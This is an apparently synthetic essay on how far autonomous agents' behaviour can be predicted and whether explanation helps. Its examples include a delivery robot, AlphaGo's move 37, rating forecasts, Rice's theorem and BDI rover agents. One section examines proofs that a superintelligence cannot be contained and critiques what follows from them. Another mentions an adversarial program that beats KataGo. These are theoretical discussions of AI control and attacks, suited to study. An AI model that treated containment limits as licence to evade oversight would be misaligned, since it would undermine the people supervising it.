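# Predicting what autonomous agents will do, and what explanation adds

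## What it means to predict an agent

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal without a person choosing each step. Examples include delivery robots, driverless cars, game-playing programs and language models that carry out tasks on a computer. People who live or work alongside such systems need some idea of what they will do. Engineers and regulators have often hoped to meet that need by making agents explainable, so that somebody can say why an agent acted as it did. Philosophers of science were debating the link between explanation and prediction long before most of these systems existed. Much of their argument applies to autonomous agents, but how it applies depends on what one is trying to predict.

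A delivery robot carrying groceries is waiting at a kerb while the pedestrian light is red. An approaching driver, the customer across the road and the company that owns the robot each want a different forecast of what it will do.

### What one might forecast

The most demanding forecast specifies the exact next action, for example that in the next half-second the robot will roll forward eleven centimetres with its front wheels two degrees to the left. Hardly anyone needs this. The driver needs to know that the robot will *not* enter the road on red. That forecast leaves nearly everything else open (the robot may wait, reverse, or turn round and go home), so a person can be sure of it without knowing the next movement. The customer cares about the outcome, groceries at the door before six, and can be confident of that without knowing the route. The company cares about a rate, which is how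 many of ten thousand crossings this year will end with a robot stuck in traffic.

The claim that an agent will rarely do something is easy to confuse with the claim that it never will. Suppose the chance $p$ that the robot enters the road on red is one in ten thousand at each crossing, and that crossings are independent. The chance of at least one entry on red in $n$ crossings is $1-(1-p)^n$, which is about 63% for ten thousand crossings. The rate is reassuring for a driver at any one crossing, but the claim that the robot will never enter on red will probably turn out false within ten thousand crossings.

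An average also doesn't show which cases are likely to fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes forecasting AI systems' success and safety as a research field, illustrates this with six imaginary driving systems that all have an average performance of 62.5%. System A's performance varies with how winding the road is and system B's with fog, so a forecaster with one measurement and a simple curve can tell fairly well which trips will go badly. For systems C and D, the forecaster needs both measurements. For E and F, the forecaster would need a much more complicated function, if there is any pattern to find. A passenger about to drive into foggy mountains could therefore get useful advice about systems A to D, but not about E or F.

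An agent's predictability is how well a stated observer, with stated information, can forecast a stated feature of its behaviour, so it is not a property of the agent alone. If $F$ is the feature and $I$ the observer's information, the forecast is a probability $P(F \mid I)$, and changing either $F$ or $I$ can completely change how predictable the agent is. For example, an observer may be able to predict the behaviour of the robot at the kerb almost perfectly at red lights but have no hope of predicting its wheel angles. More predictability is not always better. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that people use generative AI partly to get things they could not have anticipated, but want to know in advance whether the result will be good and safe.

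### The record, the reasons and the mechanism

A neighbour who has watched the robot on two hundred evenings, and seen it wait at every red light, can predict its behaviour from that record without any theory of the robot. But many different habits could produce the same record at one crossing. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, a philosophical book about what the outputs of AI systems mean, illustrate this with an imaginary network that has learned to recognise stop signs from photographs. The training shows only that the network responds to some structural property that most of the stop-sign pictures had and most of the others lacked. Stop signs in new pictures may not have that property, and a few bits of coloured tape on a sign can be enough to remove it. Similarly, the robot may have been responding to a lit lamp at the top of a vertical box rather than to red, and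 the neighbour cannot tell until the council installs horizontal lights. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the situations in which an agent was trained or observed and those it now meets. They have also proved limits on what can be inferred from even a long record.

The customer predicts what the robot will do from its reasons. A reason is a belief or goal that, for the agent, counts in favour of an action. The robot's goal is to deliver the groceries, and its map shows this crossing as the shortest way, so the customer expects it to cross here. If workmen close the crossing, the customer expects it to go round by the bridge, despite never having seen the crossing closed. Knowing the robot's reasons helps the customer predict its behaviour in new situations in a way that a record of past behaviour alone does not, provided that the customer has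 the right reasons and the robot acts on them competently.

The engineer forecasts from the mechanism, the internal process in code or in a network's activity that produces the action. If the code locks the brake whenever the camera module reports red, the engineer can rule out a whole class of movements. But someone can have access to a mechanism without understanding it. In another of Cappelen and Dever's stories, a bank turns down a woman called Lucie for a mortgage because a neural network gave her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 neurons, its roughly 150,000 weighted connections, and every number computed between her file and her score. She learns nothing about why the score was 550. Anyone with a working copy of the network could have forecast the score exactly by running her file through it the day before, without understanding the result any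 better than she did.

These sources inform one another. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, derive statements about an opaque agent's intentions from observations of its behaviour. A person first describes the agent's situations with a few plain predicates ("at kerb", "light red"). The method then estimates two sets of probabilities by counting: $P(a \mid s)$, how often the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $P(s' \mid a, s)$, how often situation $s'$ follows. The person proposes goals the agent might have, and the method uses the counts to compute how strongly the agent intends each goal at a given moment. The user must choose how detailed the description of situations should be. More detail makes the statements about intentions more reliable but harder to follow, and too little can make them wrong.

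### What each way of predicting assumes

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett sorted predictions by what the predictor assumes, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Someone taking the physical stance works out what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. For a robot, this means considering details such as the charge in the battery, the current in the motors and the friction of wet tarmac, which requires few assumptions but far too much work to be practical. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing will work as its designers intended. An engineer can then rely on the rule "red locks the brake" without considering electrons, but will be wrong if a relay sticks. Someone taking the intentional stance also assumes that the thing is rational. They work out what it ought to believe, given its position and sensors, and what it ought to want, given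 its purpose, then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants if those beliefs are true. Each added assumption saves a great deal of work but introduces many new ways to be wrong.

Dennett concluded that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense, with no deeper inner fact to discover. On this view, successful prediction is enough to justify attributing reasons to a system. Donald Davidson, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), had required more. He took a reason to be a desire, or some other favourable attitude, together with a belief that the action will serve it, and held that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. He argued that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not do it *for* that reason. The word "because" has to mark this difference, and causation is the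 obvious candidate for what the difference is.

The difference matters a great deal for prediction. Suppose the robot's memory holds two items, that the delivery is late and that the light has just turned green. Both favour rolling forward, and it rolls. The driver should worry about the next evening when the robot is late and the light is red if the lateness made it roll, but not if the green light did. A counterfactual is a changed version of a situation, used to ask what the agent would have done in it. A faithful explanation reports what in fact caused the behaviour, and only such an explanation gives the driver the right answer about that other evening, except by luck. Davidson did not think this would yield a science of action, however. A reason can cause an action without any precise law linking reasons of that kind to actions of that kind, and without such laws forecasts from reasons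 stay rough.

### Explanation as prediction after the fact

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, had a more ambitious picture. They too put desires and beliefs among the causes of action, since both are present before it, and saw no difference in form between explaining what a person did and explaining why mercury rises in a thermometer. Every explanation, on their account, is an argument with this shape:

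$$C_1, \dots, C_k,\; L_1, \dots, L_r \;\vdash\; E$$

The $C$s state particular conditions, the $L$s are general laws, and $E$ describes the event. $E$ must follow logically from the conditions and laws together, but not from the conditions alone, and these premises must be testable and true. For the robot, the law might be that the brake stays locked whenever the camera module reports red. The condition would then be that the module reported red at 17:02, and $E$ would be that the robot stood still at 17:02.

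A prediction has the same form as an explanation. We call it an explanation if someone supplies the premises after $E$ has happened, and a prediction if someone derives $E$ from them beforehand. So an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had it in time could have used it to predict the event. Hempel and Oppenheim knew that ordinary explanations fall short of this. For example, people say that a car turned over because a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone.

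They were especially wary of motives that someone thinks up after the deed. An example they credit to Edgar Zilsel, a philosopher and sociologist, concerns a town under long bombardment. We can understand equally well why its people's morale would collapse or why they would become defiant. An explanation that fits either result predicts neither, however satisfying it feels, and the intentional stance is easy to misuse in this way when people apply it to actions that have already happened.

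Even an honest explanation of an action by its motives may determine less about the action than it seems to. *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (Hempel, 1965) discusses a slip of the pen by Freud, who wrote a date in October when he meant September and attributed the slip to a wish that a patient due in October were already there. If we accept that he had this wish, and that there is a law that slips express wishes, it follows that he would make some slip expressing the wish, but not that he would write that date on that sheet. Hempel called such an account a partial explanation. Forecasts based on an agent's reasons tend to be partial in the same way, predicting the kind of action and the outcome well but the exact movement poorly.

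Knowing a system is also not enough to forecast what it will do. Hempel noted that even astronomers do not predict the future strictly from the present, because they also need the premise that nothing will interfere, for instance that no unexpected comet will hit Mars, and that premise is itself about the future. Similarly, an engineer who knows the robot's code perfectly still has to assume that no child will kick the robot into the road.

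Critics began attacking the thesis around 1957. The philosopher Michael Scriven, who held that evolutionary biology explains a great deal but predicts rather little, gave the best-known counterexample in 1959. Paresis is a late disease of the nervous system that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and most of them never get it. A patient's untreated syphilis explains why he has paresis, but a doctor who had known about the syphilis beforehand should have predicted that he would not develop paresis.

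By 1965 Hempel had split the thesis in two. He defended the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but conceded that the converse, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, was open to question. He based the defence on a general condition that an answer to "why did this happen?" must show that the event was to be expected, at least with reasonable probability. Untreated syphilis does not make paresis probable enough to meet this condition, so by this standard it does not explain paresis. He compared this to a sweepstake, where only ticket-holders can win but holding a ticket does not explain winning.

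The defence is consistent, but it implies that much of what doctors, historians and accident investigators do is not explanation. If the robot stops on a tram track because a wheel has caught in the groove, an investigator will say that the groove explains the accident, even though the robot had crossed it a thousand times before. It seems better to accept this as an explanation and deny that being able to explain an event means being able to predict it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also uses the example of a delivery robot, one that fails to take a parcel to its destination. The important question in that example is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, and a good explanation afterwards does not answer it.

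The barometer is the standard example of prediction without explanation. A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, and the inference can even be written as a deduction from a regularity, but as Douglas (2009) remarks in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, it is a lousy explanation of the weather. Suppose a small lamp on the robot's mast blinks just before the robot moves off, because the controller that starts the motors also lights the lamp. Drivers will soon learn to use the lamp to predict accurately when the robot will move. If someone then fits a new bulb that stays dark, the robot will move off without warning. The lamp was a good predictor only while nobody interfered with the connection, and the drivers had no way of knowing when that would end. An engineer who knew what starts the motors would not have been misled by the dark lamp.

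By the late 1960s most philosophers had given up the thesis, and prediction largely dropped out of their theories of explanation. Douglas thinks they overreacted. She proposes that explanations are tools for generating new predictions, so we should judge a scientific explanation by its testable predictions about cases nobody has yet looked at. She does not want to restore the logical identity that Hempel and Oppenheim defended, and her looser connection suits agents better. An explanation of the robot's behaviour is useful if a person who has it predicts the robot's behaviour better in the cases of the dark lamp, the horizontal traffic light and the late delivery than a person who lacks it, and we can measure that difference.

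### Explaining people without opening their heads

If explanation helps with prediction, it may not have to come from the mechanism. Cappelen and Dever close their book by arguing that explanation does not require knowledge of internal structure, since people have long explained and justified their own and one another's actions while knowing nothing about the computational structure of the brain. They find it "exceedingly tempting" to go further and call such knowledge irrelevant, which would mean that people who hope to explain AI systems by studying their networks are looking in the wrong place.

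One can accept the premise but reject the conclusion. People can predict one another without neuroscience because they are so alike. The person across the table has a brain much like one's own, gets hungry and frightened in much the same way, and grew up learning a language among other people. This likeness lets an observer predict what she will do by imagining being in her place, without knowing how her brain works. Cappelen and Dever themselves note that AI systems differ from people in their physical and computational build and in their abilities, and that they have no childhood. Asking "what would I do?" is therefore a poor way to predict what the robot at the kerb will do.

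This reply has limits. Hempel and Oppenheim argued that empathy is neither necessary nor sufficient for explaining an action. A psychiatrist can sometimes predict a psychotic patient's behavior from general principles without being able to imagine the patient's state of mind, and people who feel strong empathy often misjudge one another. So predictions can rest on tested regularities instead of a common nature. For a new kind of agent, though, someone must first establish those regularities from a record that may not apply to the next situation, as with the stop-sign network. Cappelen and Dever's argument shows that an explanation doesn't need to include the mechanism, but it leaves open whether knowing the mechanism would improve a forecast. There is more reason to expect that it would for agents unlike ourselves.

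### Legible and predictable motion

An agent's designers can also shape its behaviour so that onlookers read it more easily, and here roboticists found that two things people had lumped together pull apart. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, define them as inferences in opposite directions. Motion is predictable if it is what an observer expects once she knows the goal. Motion is legible if it lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly. With $\xi$ for a whole path, $\xi_0$ for its opening stretch and $G$ for the robot's actual goal, predictable motion makes $P(\xi \mid G)$ high and legible motion makes $P(G \mid \xi_0)$ high. Their model assumes that the observer expects efficient movement, so that the costlier a path is as a way to a goal, the less probable she finds it. Bayes' rule then connects the two:

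$$P(G \mid \xi_0) = \frac{P(\xi_0 \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} P(\xi_0 \mid G')\,P(G')}$$

A robot is heading for a pharmacy across the road. A bakery stands next to the pharmacy, on its left, and an observer thinks the two are equally likely destinations. If the robot sets off almost straight ahead, she might think a robot going to the pharmacy would start that way with probability 0.6, and one going to the bakery with probability 0.5. Her confidence in the pharmacy is then 0.6/1.1, or about 55%. If the robot instead swings wide to the right at once, the probabilities might be 0.1 and 0.01. She did not expect the swing, but it raises her confidence in the pharmacy to 0.1/0.11, or about 91%.

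Dragan and colleagues confirmed in experiments that the two properties can conflict in practice. Exaggeration helps only up to a limit. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) capped how surprising a path could become. In tests with novice users, legibility rose up to the cap, but beyond it people became confused and much less sure of the robot's goal.

Inferring a goal from a movement is a simple form of explanation, and the same term, $P(\xi_0 \mid G)$, appears in both that inference and the forecast. Hempel and Oppenheim were right that explanation and prediction are related, but it is still possible to get better at one by getting worse at the other.

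### Scoring a forecast

Testing whether an explanation helps requires a score and something to compare it with. The simplest score for yes-or-no forecasts is accuracy, the share that are correct. Probability forecasts are often judged by the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who gives "the robot will wait" a probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if it waits and 0.81 if it doesn't.

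A prediction score means little without a baseline, which is the score a forecaster reaches without the explanation or tool under test. If a robot waits on 95 of every 100 arrivals at the kerb, a person who always answers "it will wait" is 95% accurate, even if they have never seen a robot. An engineer who reaches 96% after studying the robot's logs has gained one percentage point from them, so a report that gave only the 96% would mislead.

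For rare events, researchers often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a forecaster ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 trips a risk score in advance, and 5 of them fail. There are 5 × 95 = 475 ways to pair a failed trip with a successful one. If the failed trip had the higher score in 380 of those pairs, and there were no ties, the AUROC is 380/475 = 0.8. Giving every trip the same score yields only 0.5, even though predicting success for every trip would be 95% accurate. But AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a forecaster can have a high AUROC and still put every risk ten times too high.

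Researchers usually evaluate an explanation by its simulatability, which is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the system's outputs. In a forward test, the observer sees a situation and the explanation, then predicts what the agent does in that situation. The explanation can give away the answer, as "it waited since the light was red" does. In a counterfactual test, the observer also sees what the agent did, and predicts what it would do in a changed version of the situation, say with the light red and the delivery late. An explanation that only reveals the original action no longer helps, so this test comes much closer to what the driver wanted to know. Researchers have run such tests on language models that explain their own answers. In both forms, the observers' score should be compared with a baseline, the score of observers who saw everything except the explanation.

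A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The robot's safety case might rest on its code, test record and forecast failure rate. It might support crossing two-lane streets with working lights in daylight but provide no evidence about crossing tram tracks at night.

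## A game program that beats its makers

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid to surround territory. No program had beaten a player of Lee's class before, but AlphaGo won four games to one. Its developers could not have beaten Lee themselves or told him what their program would play next.

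### Move 37

The best-known move of the match came in the second game, on 10 March. On move 37, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Go teachers discourage pressing from that height because it gives the opponent too much territory along the side. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo and then advised DeepMind, told Google Arts & Culture that no experienced human would ever have played it. When he saw the move on the board, he was puzzled for about ten seconds before he understood how it worked with AlphaGo's eighteen earlier stones. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, and Google DeepMind quotes him as saying that this move changed his mind.

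According to Google's blog account of the match, the chance of a human playing move 37 was 1 in 10,000. DeepMind had first trained AlphaGo on thousands of expert games, so the program could forecast what a human would do in each position. It then improved by playing against versions of itself, and during a game it searched ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. The 1 in 10,000 figure is a forecast of human play, not an estimate of how likely AlphaGo was to play the move. Asking what a strong human would play was therefore a very poor way to predict AlphaGo's choice here.

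Lee also played a surprising move in the fourth game, move 78, to which DeepMind gave the same odds of 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo answered with a mistake and lost the game.

### Forecasting the winner

A rating system can turn old results into a forecast of new ones without looking at a single move. Arpad Elo, a physicist, devised the best-known one for chess. Each player has a rating $R$, which goes up after results better than the system expected and down after worse ones. The expected score of player A against player B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

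$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The scoring rule in the Seoul match made draws impossible, so 0.91 would be the chance of winning a game there. If games are independent, a player with that advantage wins a five-game match about 99.3% of the time but loses at least one of five games about 38% of the time. Someone who knew only the two ratings could therefore be nearly certain who would win the match and fairly confident who would win each game, but have no idea which moves would be played.

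But hardly anyone had a good forecast of the winner before the match either. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Lee expected to win in a landslide, and DeepMind writes that the result surprised everyone, including its own staff. AlphaGo's public record against professionals consisted of five games against Fan Hui, a much weaker player than Lee. DeepMind had made the program considerably stronger since then, so people were forecasting from the record of a different agent.

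The forecasts improved once there were relevant games to learn from. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a log that DeepMind's chief executive kept during the match, includes a prediction that the Korean professional Song Taegon made after game four. Song thought that Lee could now read AlphaGo better and that the last game would be far closer. The game was close until the end, and AlphaGo won.

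Ratings can also fail when there is plenty of data, because they treat strength as a single number. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, and reported in 2023 that it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Yet human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, could easily beat the attacking program. No set of ratings can fit all three results. A forecaster who relied on KataGo's excellent record against earlier opponents would have been wrong about nearly every game against the attacking program.

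### Ignorance of the move and confidence in the result

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had described this kind of situation in blog posts from 2008 as "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". An amateur watching a grandmaster play another amateur cannot predict the grandmaster's next move but is sure that the grandmaster will win. If the spectator could always predict the next move, he could play it himself, and the grandmaster would have no advantage over him.

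Yudkowsky insisted that this differs from the unpredictability of a random number generator. In a thought experiment along the lines of his posts, the amateur writes down well-calibrated probabilities for the grandmaster's possible moves in every position, and a machine then picks moves at random with those probabilities. The amateur is as uncertain about the machine's next move as he was about the grandmaster's. But he should bet on the grandmaster and against the machine, because the machine will sooner or later pick one of the bad moves that he could not rule out. He knows that the grandmaster's moves will fit together into a win, and he cannot express that knowledge as a list of probabilities for single moves.

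This knowledge depends on two conditions that Go meets and most settings do not. First, everyone in Seoul knew that AlphaGo's goal was to win, because DeepMind had built it for that and the rules defined winning. Second, only the result mattered, because AlphaGo could win by any sequence of moves without harming anyone. A system built to cure a disease might be just as likely to succeed, but people would care very much how it did so. A confident forecast of success could therefore support a bet on the match, but it would be weak evidence in a safety case for an agent allowed to act freely in a hospital.

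### Must the predictor be as clever as the agent?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the amateur's predicament into an impossibility proof. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines superintelligence as a system smarter than any person, and argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
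2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence, which the definition rules out.

Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions such a system will take, even knowing its final goals. He grants that forecasts better than chance remain possible, and cites work by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes whose details can't be predicted without running every step still have predictable large-scale behaviour. The first step therefore applies only to predicting *every* decision exactly. Forecasting one feature, such as the winner or whether the program will resign before move 50, does not enable anybody to play like AlphaGo, so the proof does not rule it out. Even single moves are often easy to predict. When a chess grandmaster's queen is under attack and has one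 safe square, a beginner can say where it will go.

The second step is weaker than it looks. Someone who couldn't find move 37 alone could still predict it by running a working copy of AlphaGo on the position after move 36. Yampolskiy could reply that the copy is then doing the predicting. That is a fair point about the unaided human mind, but engineers and regulators can use such tools, and they can spend a week on a decision that the agent made in a minute. In practice, the difficulty is getting the copy to behave like the original. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that a second AlphaGo trained on the same human games might never have tried such moves against itself, and so never have learned their value. The finished program also had some randomness during play. And a copy has to receive the same inputs as the original, which is simple for a Go board but much harder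 for an agent that reacts to traffic or the internet.

The third step treats intelligence as a single scale, on which matching someone's decisions means matching their ability. Yampolskiy goes further and suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the agent and its predictor. The match in Seoul fits this rule badly, because Lee's move 78 was as improbable as AlphaGo's move 37 by DeepMind's figures, yet Lee lost the match.

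Systems with no intelligence can be unpredictable too. Musiolik, in *Predictability of AI Decisions*, a book chapter from the German Aerospace Center, argues that learning agents can behave chaotically, meaning that a tiny difference at the start grows until it changes the outcome. Repeatedly replacing a number $x$ between 0 and 1 with $4x(1-x)$ is enough to produce chaos. An error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step, so someone who knows $x$ to nine decimal places can no longer predict it after about thirty steps. Yet for almost every starting value, $x$ is below 0.5 half the time over a long run. Musiolik likewise proposes a statistical model of the risks that follow a decision instead of a forecast of the decision itself.

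If people build an agent because it finds better actions than they can, they should expect not to foresee some of those actions. Yampolskiy's argument still supports this modest but useful conclusion. His further claim that AI will never be 100% safe goes beyond the proof, because people can be sure that an agent will never do a certain thing without knowing what it will do instead.

### What no general procedure can decide

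A different argument comes from the theory of computation. It needs no assumption about intelligence and applies even to observers with unlimited time. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general procedure can determine whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run for ever, which is now called the halting problem.

For the proof, suppose a program $H$ always answered this question correctly. A programmer could then write a program $D$ that takes the text of any program $p$ and uses $H$ to check whether $p$ would stop if given its own text as input. $D$ runs for ever if the answer is that $p$ would stop, and stops if the answer is that $p$ would run for ever. When $D$ is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what $H$ predicts, so $H$ is wrong and no such program can exist.

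Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953. His theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can tell correctly, for every program, whether that program has it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as whether it is shorter than a thousand lines. It also doesn't cover questions with a time limit, such as whether a program stops within a million steps, because one can run the program for that many steps and see.

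Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that works on all programs, though people often take it to mean that nobody can prove how a program will behave. Anyone who can read a three-line program that prints the number 7 and stops can prove what it will do. A checker can also avoid the theorem by returning "safe" when it finds a proof, "unsafe" when it finds a counterexample, and "don't know" otherwise. Such a checker is never wrong, and the theorem only guarantees that it will sometimes return "don't know". Engineers who want a proof therefore write the program in a restricted form that their checker can handle, and they have done this for agents whose reasons are written in their code.

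### A proof about containing superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied these results to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021). They considered a procedure $\mathrm{Harm}(R, D)$ that would decide, for any program $R$ and any input $D$, whether running $R$ on $D$ will harm humans. The input $D$ here is the state of the world. A second procedure, $\mathrm{Control}(R, D)$, would block the program if the answer is yes and let it run otherwise.

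To show that no such $\mathrm{Harm}$ exists, the paper constructs a program with two instructions. The first runs an arbitrary program $T$ on an input $I$, in isolation. The second executes a command that harms humans, and is reached only if $T$ stops. Anyone who could decide whether the whole program is harmful could therefore decide whether $T$ stops, for every $T$ and $I$, which Turing and Church had shown to be impossible.

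The proof is valid, but it has very little to do with superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any other program, which an ordinary laptop can already do, and that its language contains a command for harming people. The second assumption makes the example easy to deal with, because an engineer can delete the harmful command without knowing whether the program would ever reach it. Real harm is hard to contain because it doesn't come as a labelled instruction, and the same action, such as opening a valve, can be harmless or deadly depending on the circumstances.

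The definition of containment is also very demanding, because it requires a control that blocks harmful programs and allows all others. A control that blocks whatever it cannot prove safe fails this definition, although it would contain the machine. It would also block useful programs, and how many depends on how people write them. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as train scheduling, but argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change needs unrestricted programs and the whole world as its input. They may be right, but that is a judgement about engineering that the theorem does not establish.

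Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the practical difficulty with busy beavers, an example that has since weakened their case. A busy beaver is a very small program, of a fixed size, that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping. Among machines with five internal states, the record-holder ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had been able to show whether about forty others would ever stop. Alfonseca and colleagues reasoned that inspecting a superintelligence must be harder still. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining five-state machine with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed the old record-holder as the champion. The general problem of whether a program will stop is undecidable, but people still decided each of these cases with methods that suited it, although this took decades even for programs that fit on an index card.

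*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes that Rice's theorem can settle in general whether a machine has traits such as being contained or moral. The theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes, and whether a machine is contained also depends on the walls around it. De Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the undecidability and conclude that developers should assemble systems from parts they have already proved acceptable, and require every run to end, instead of building an arbitrary system and trying to test it afterwards. Nobody knows how to build anything like AlphaGo's networks this way while keeping their strength.

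### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

If observers cannot foresee a stronger player's moves because they lack something the player has learned, extracting that knowledge and teaching it to them might help. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

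They looked for concepts as directions in the network's internal activity. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line that its search had also considered. With $z_t^+$ for the network's activity at step $t$ of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ for the same step of the worse one, they computed

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \;\text{ for all } t$$

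The condition requires the concept $v$ to be at least as strongly present throughout the preferred line as in the other line. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in $v$ leaves most of them at zero, which keeps the concept simple.

This produces many candidates, most of them useless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. They trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept, and kept the concept only if that version then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. They also removed about a quarter of the rest because patterns from human games accounted for those concepts as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did.

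Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculated continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or a description for any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

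| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn weakens Black's king, and a few moves later AlphaZero can give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better. Without that pawn move, White would be lost. A player who understands this can also tell in which similar positions AlphaZero would not make the detour.

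All four grandmasters improved, but the evidence is weak. Results got better on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but with this pattern of rises and falls, an ordinary standard error across thirteen concepts would be at least about 0.3. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions. The test on the weaker program did include such a comparison, and the program learned much more from the concept positions than from random ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study phase may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves, and they call the result a proof of concept.

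The study gives some support to the idea that explanation can restore the ability to predict, if worked examples count as explanation. The examples restored only part of that ability, in positions the researchers had selected because a concept applied there, and top grandmasters still missed about half of AlphaZero's moves. The result also fits Yampolskiy's argument surprisingly well. In chess, predicting a much stronger player's move is nearly the same task as finding a good move, and the grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero by learning to play a little more like it.

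## Agents whose reasons are written into their program

Some engineers write an agent's reasons into its code as separate items that a person can read. AlphaGo's engineers, by contrast, could not read the reason for a move out of its network. The best-known design with readable reasons is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which takes its terms from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning in the 1980s. An observer who predicts a BDI agent's actions from its beliefs and goals uses the same items that the program uses to choose those actions.

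### One decision by a rover

A BDI program keeps a store of beliefs, which are short logical statements about the agent and its surroundings and may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing at the moment. The programmer also supplies a library of plans. In Gwendolen, one of several programming languages for such agents, each plan has the form

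$$\text{trigger} : \text{guard} \leftarrow \text{body}$$

A plan's trigger is an event, such as a new belief or a new goal. Its guard is what the agent must believe for the plan to apply, and its body is the list of steps to take.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) applies the design to a wheeled rover in a store for low-level nuclear waste. The rover patrols a set of waypoints, takes a radiation reading at each, and must keep a certain distance from the steel drums of waste. A BDI agent makes the high-level decisions, such as where to go next. Neural networks do only narrower jobs, such as classifying camera images.

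Suppose the rover is on its way from Waypoint A to Waypoint B. One decision cycle then goes as follows:

1. The sensors deliver a reading, which the software turns into the belief that there is an obstacle between A and B.
2. The new belief triggers a search through the plans. The rover must not collide with obstacles, so it can't carry on to B.
3. The agent drops the intention of reaching B and picks a plan whose guard is true, which is to go to Waypoint C.
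4. The agent sends commands to the motors. A component called the Explainer stores the sensor reading, the belief and the plan that the belief triggered.

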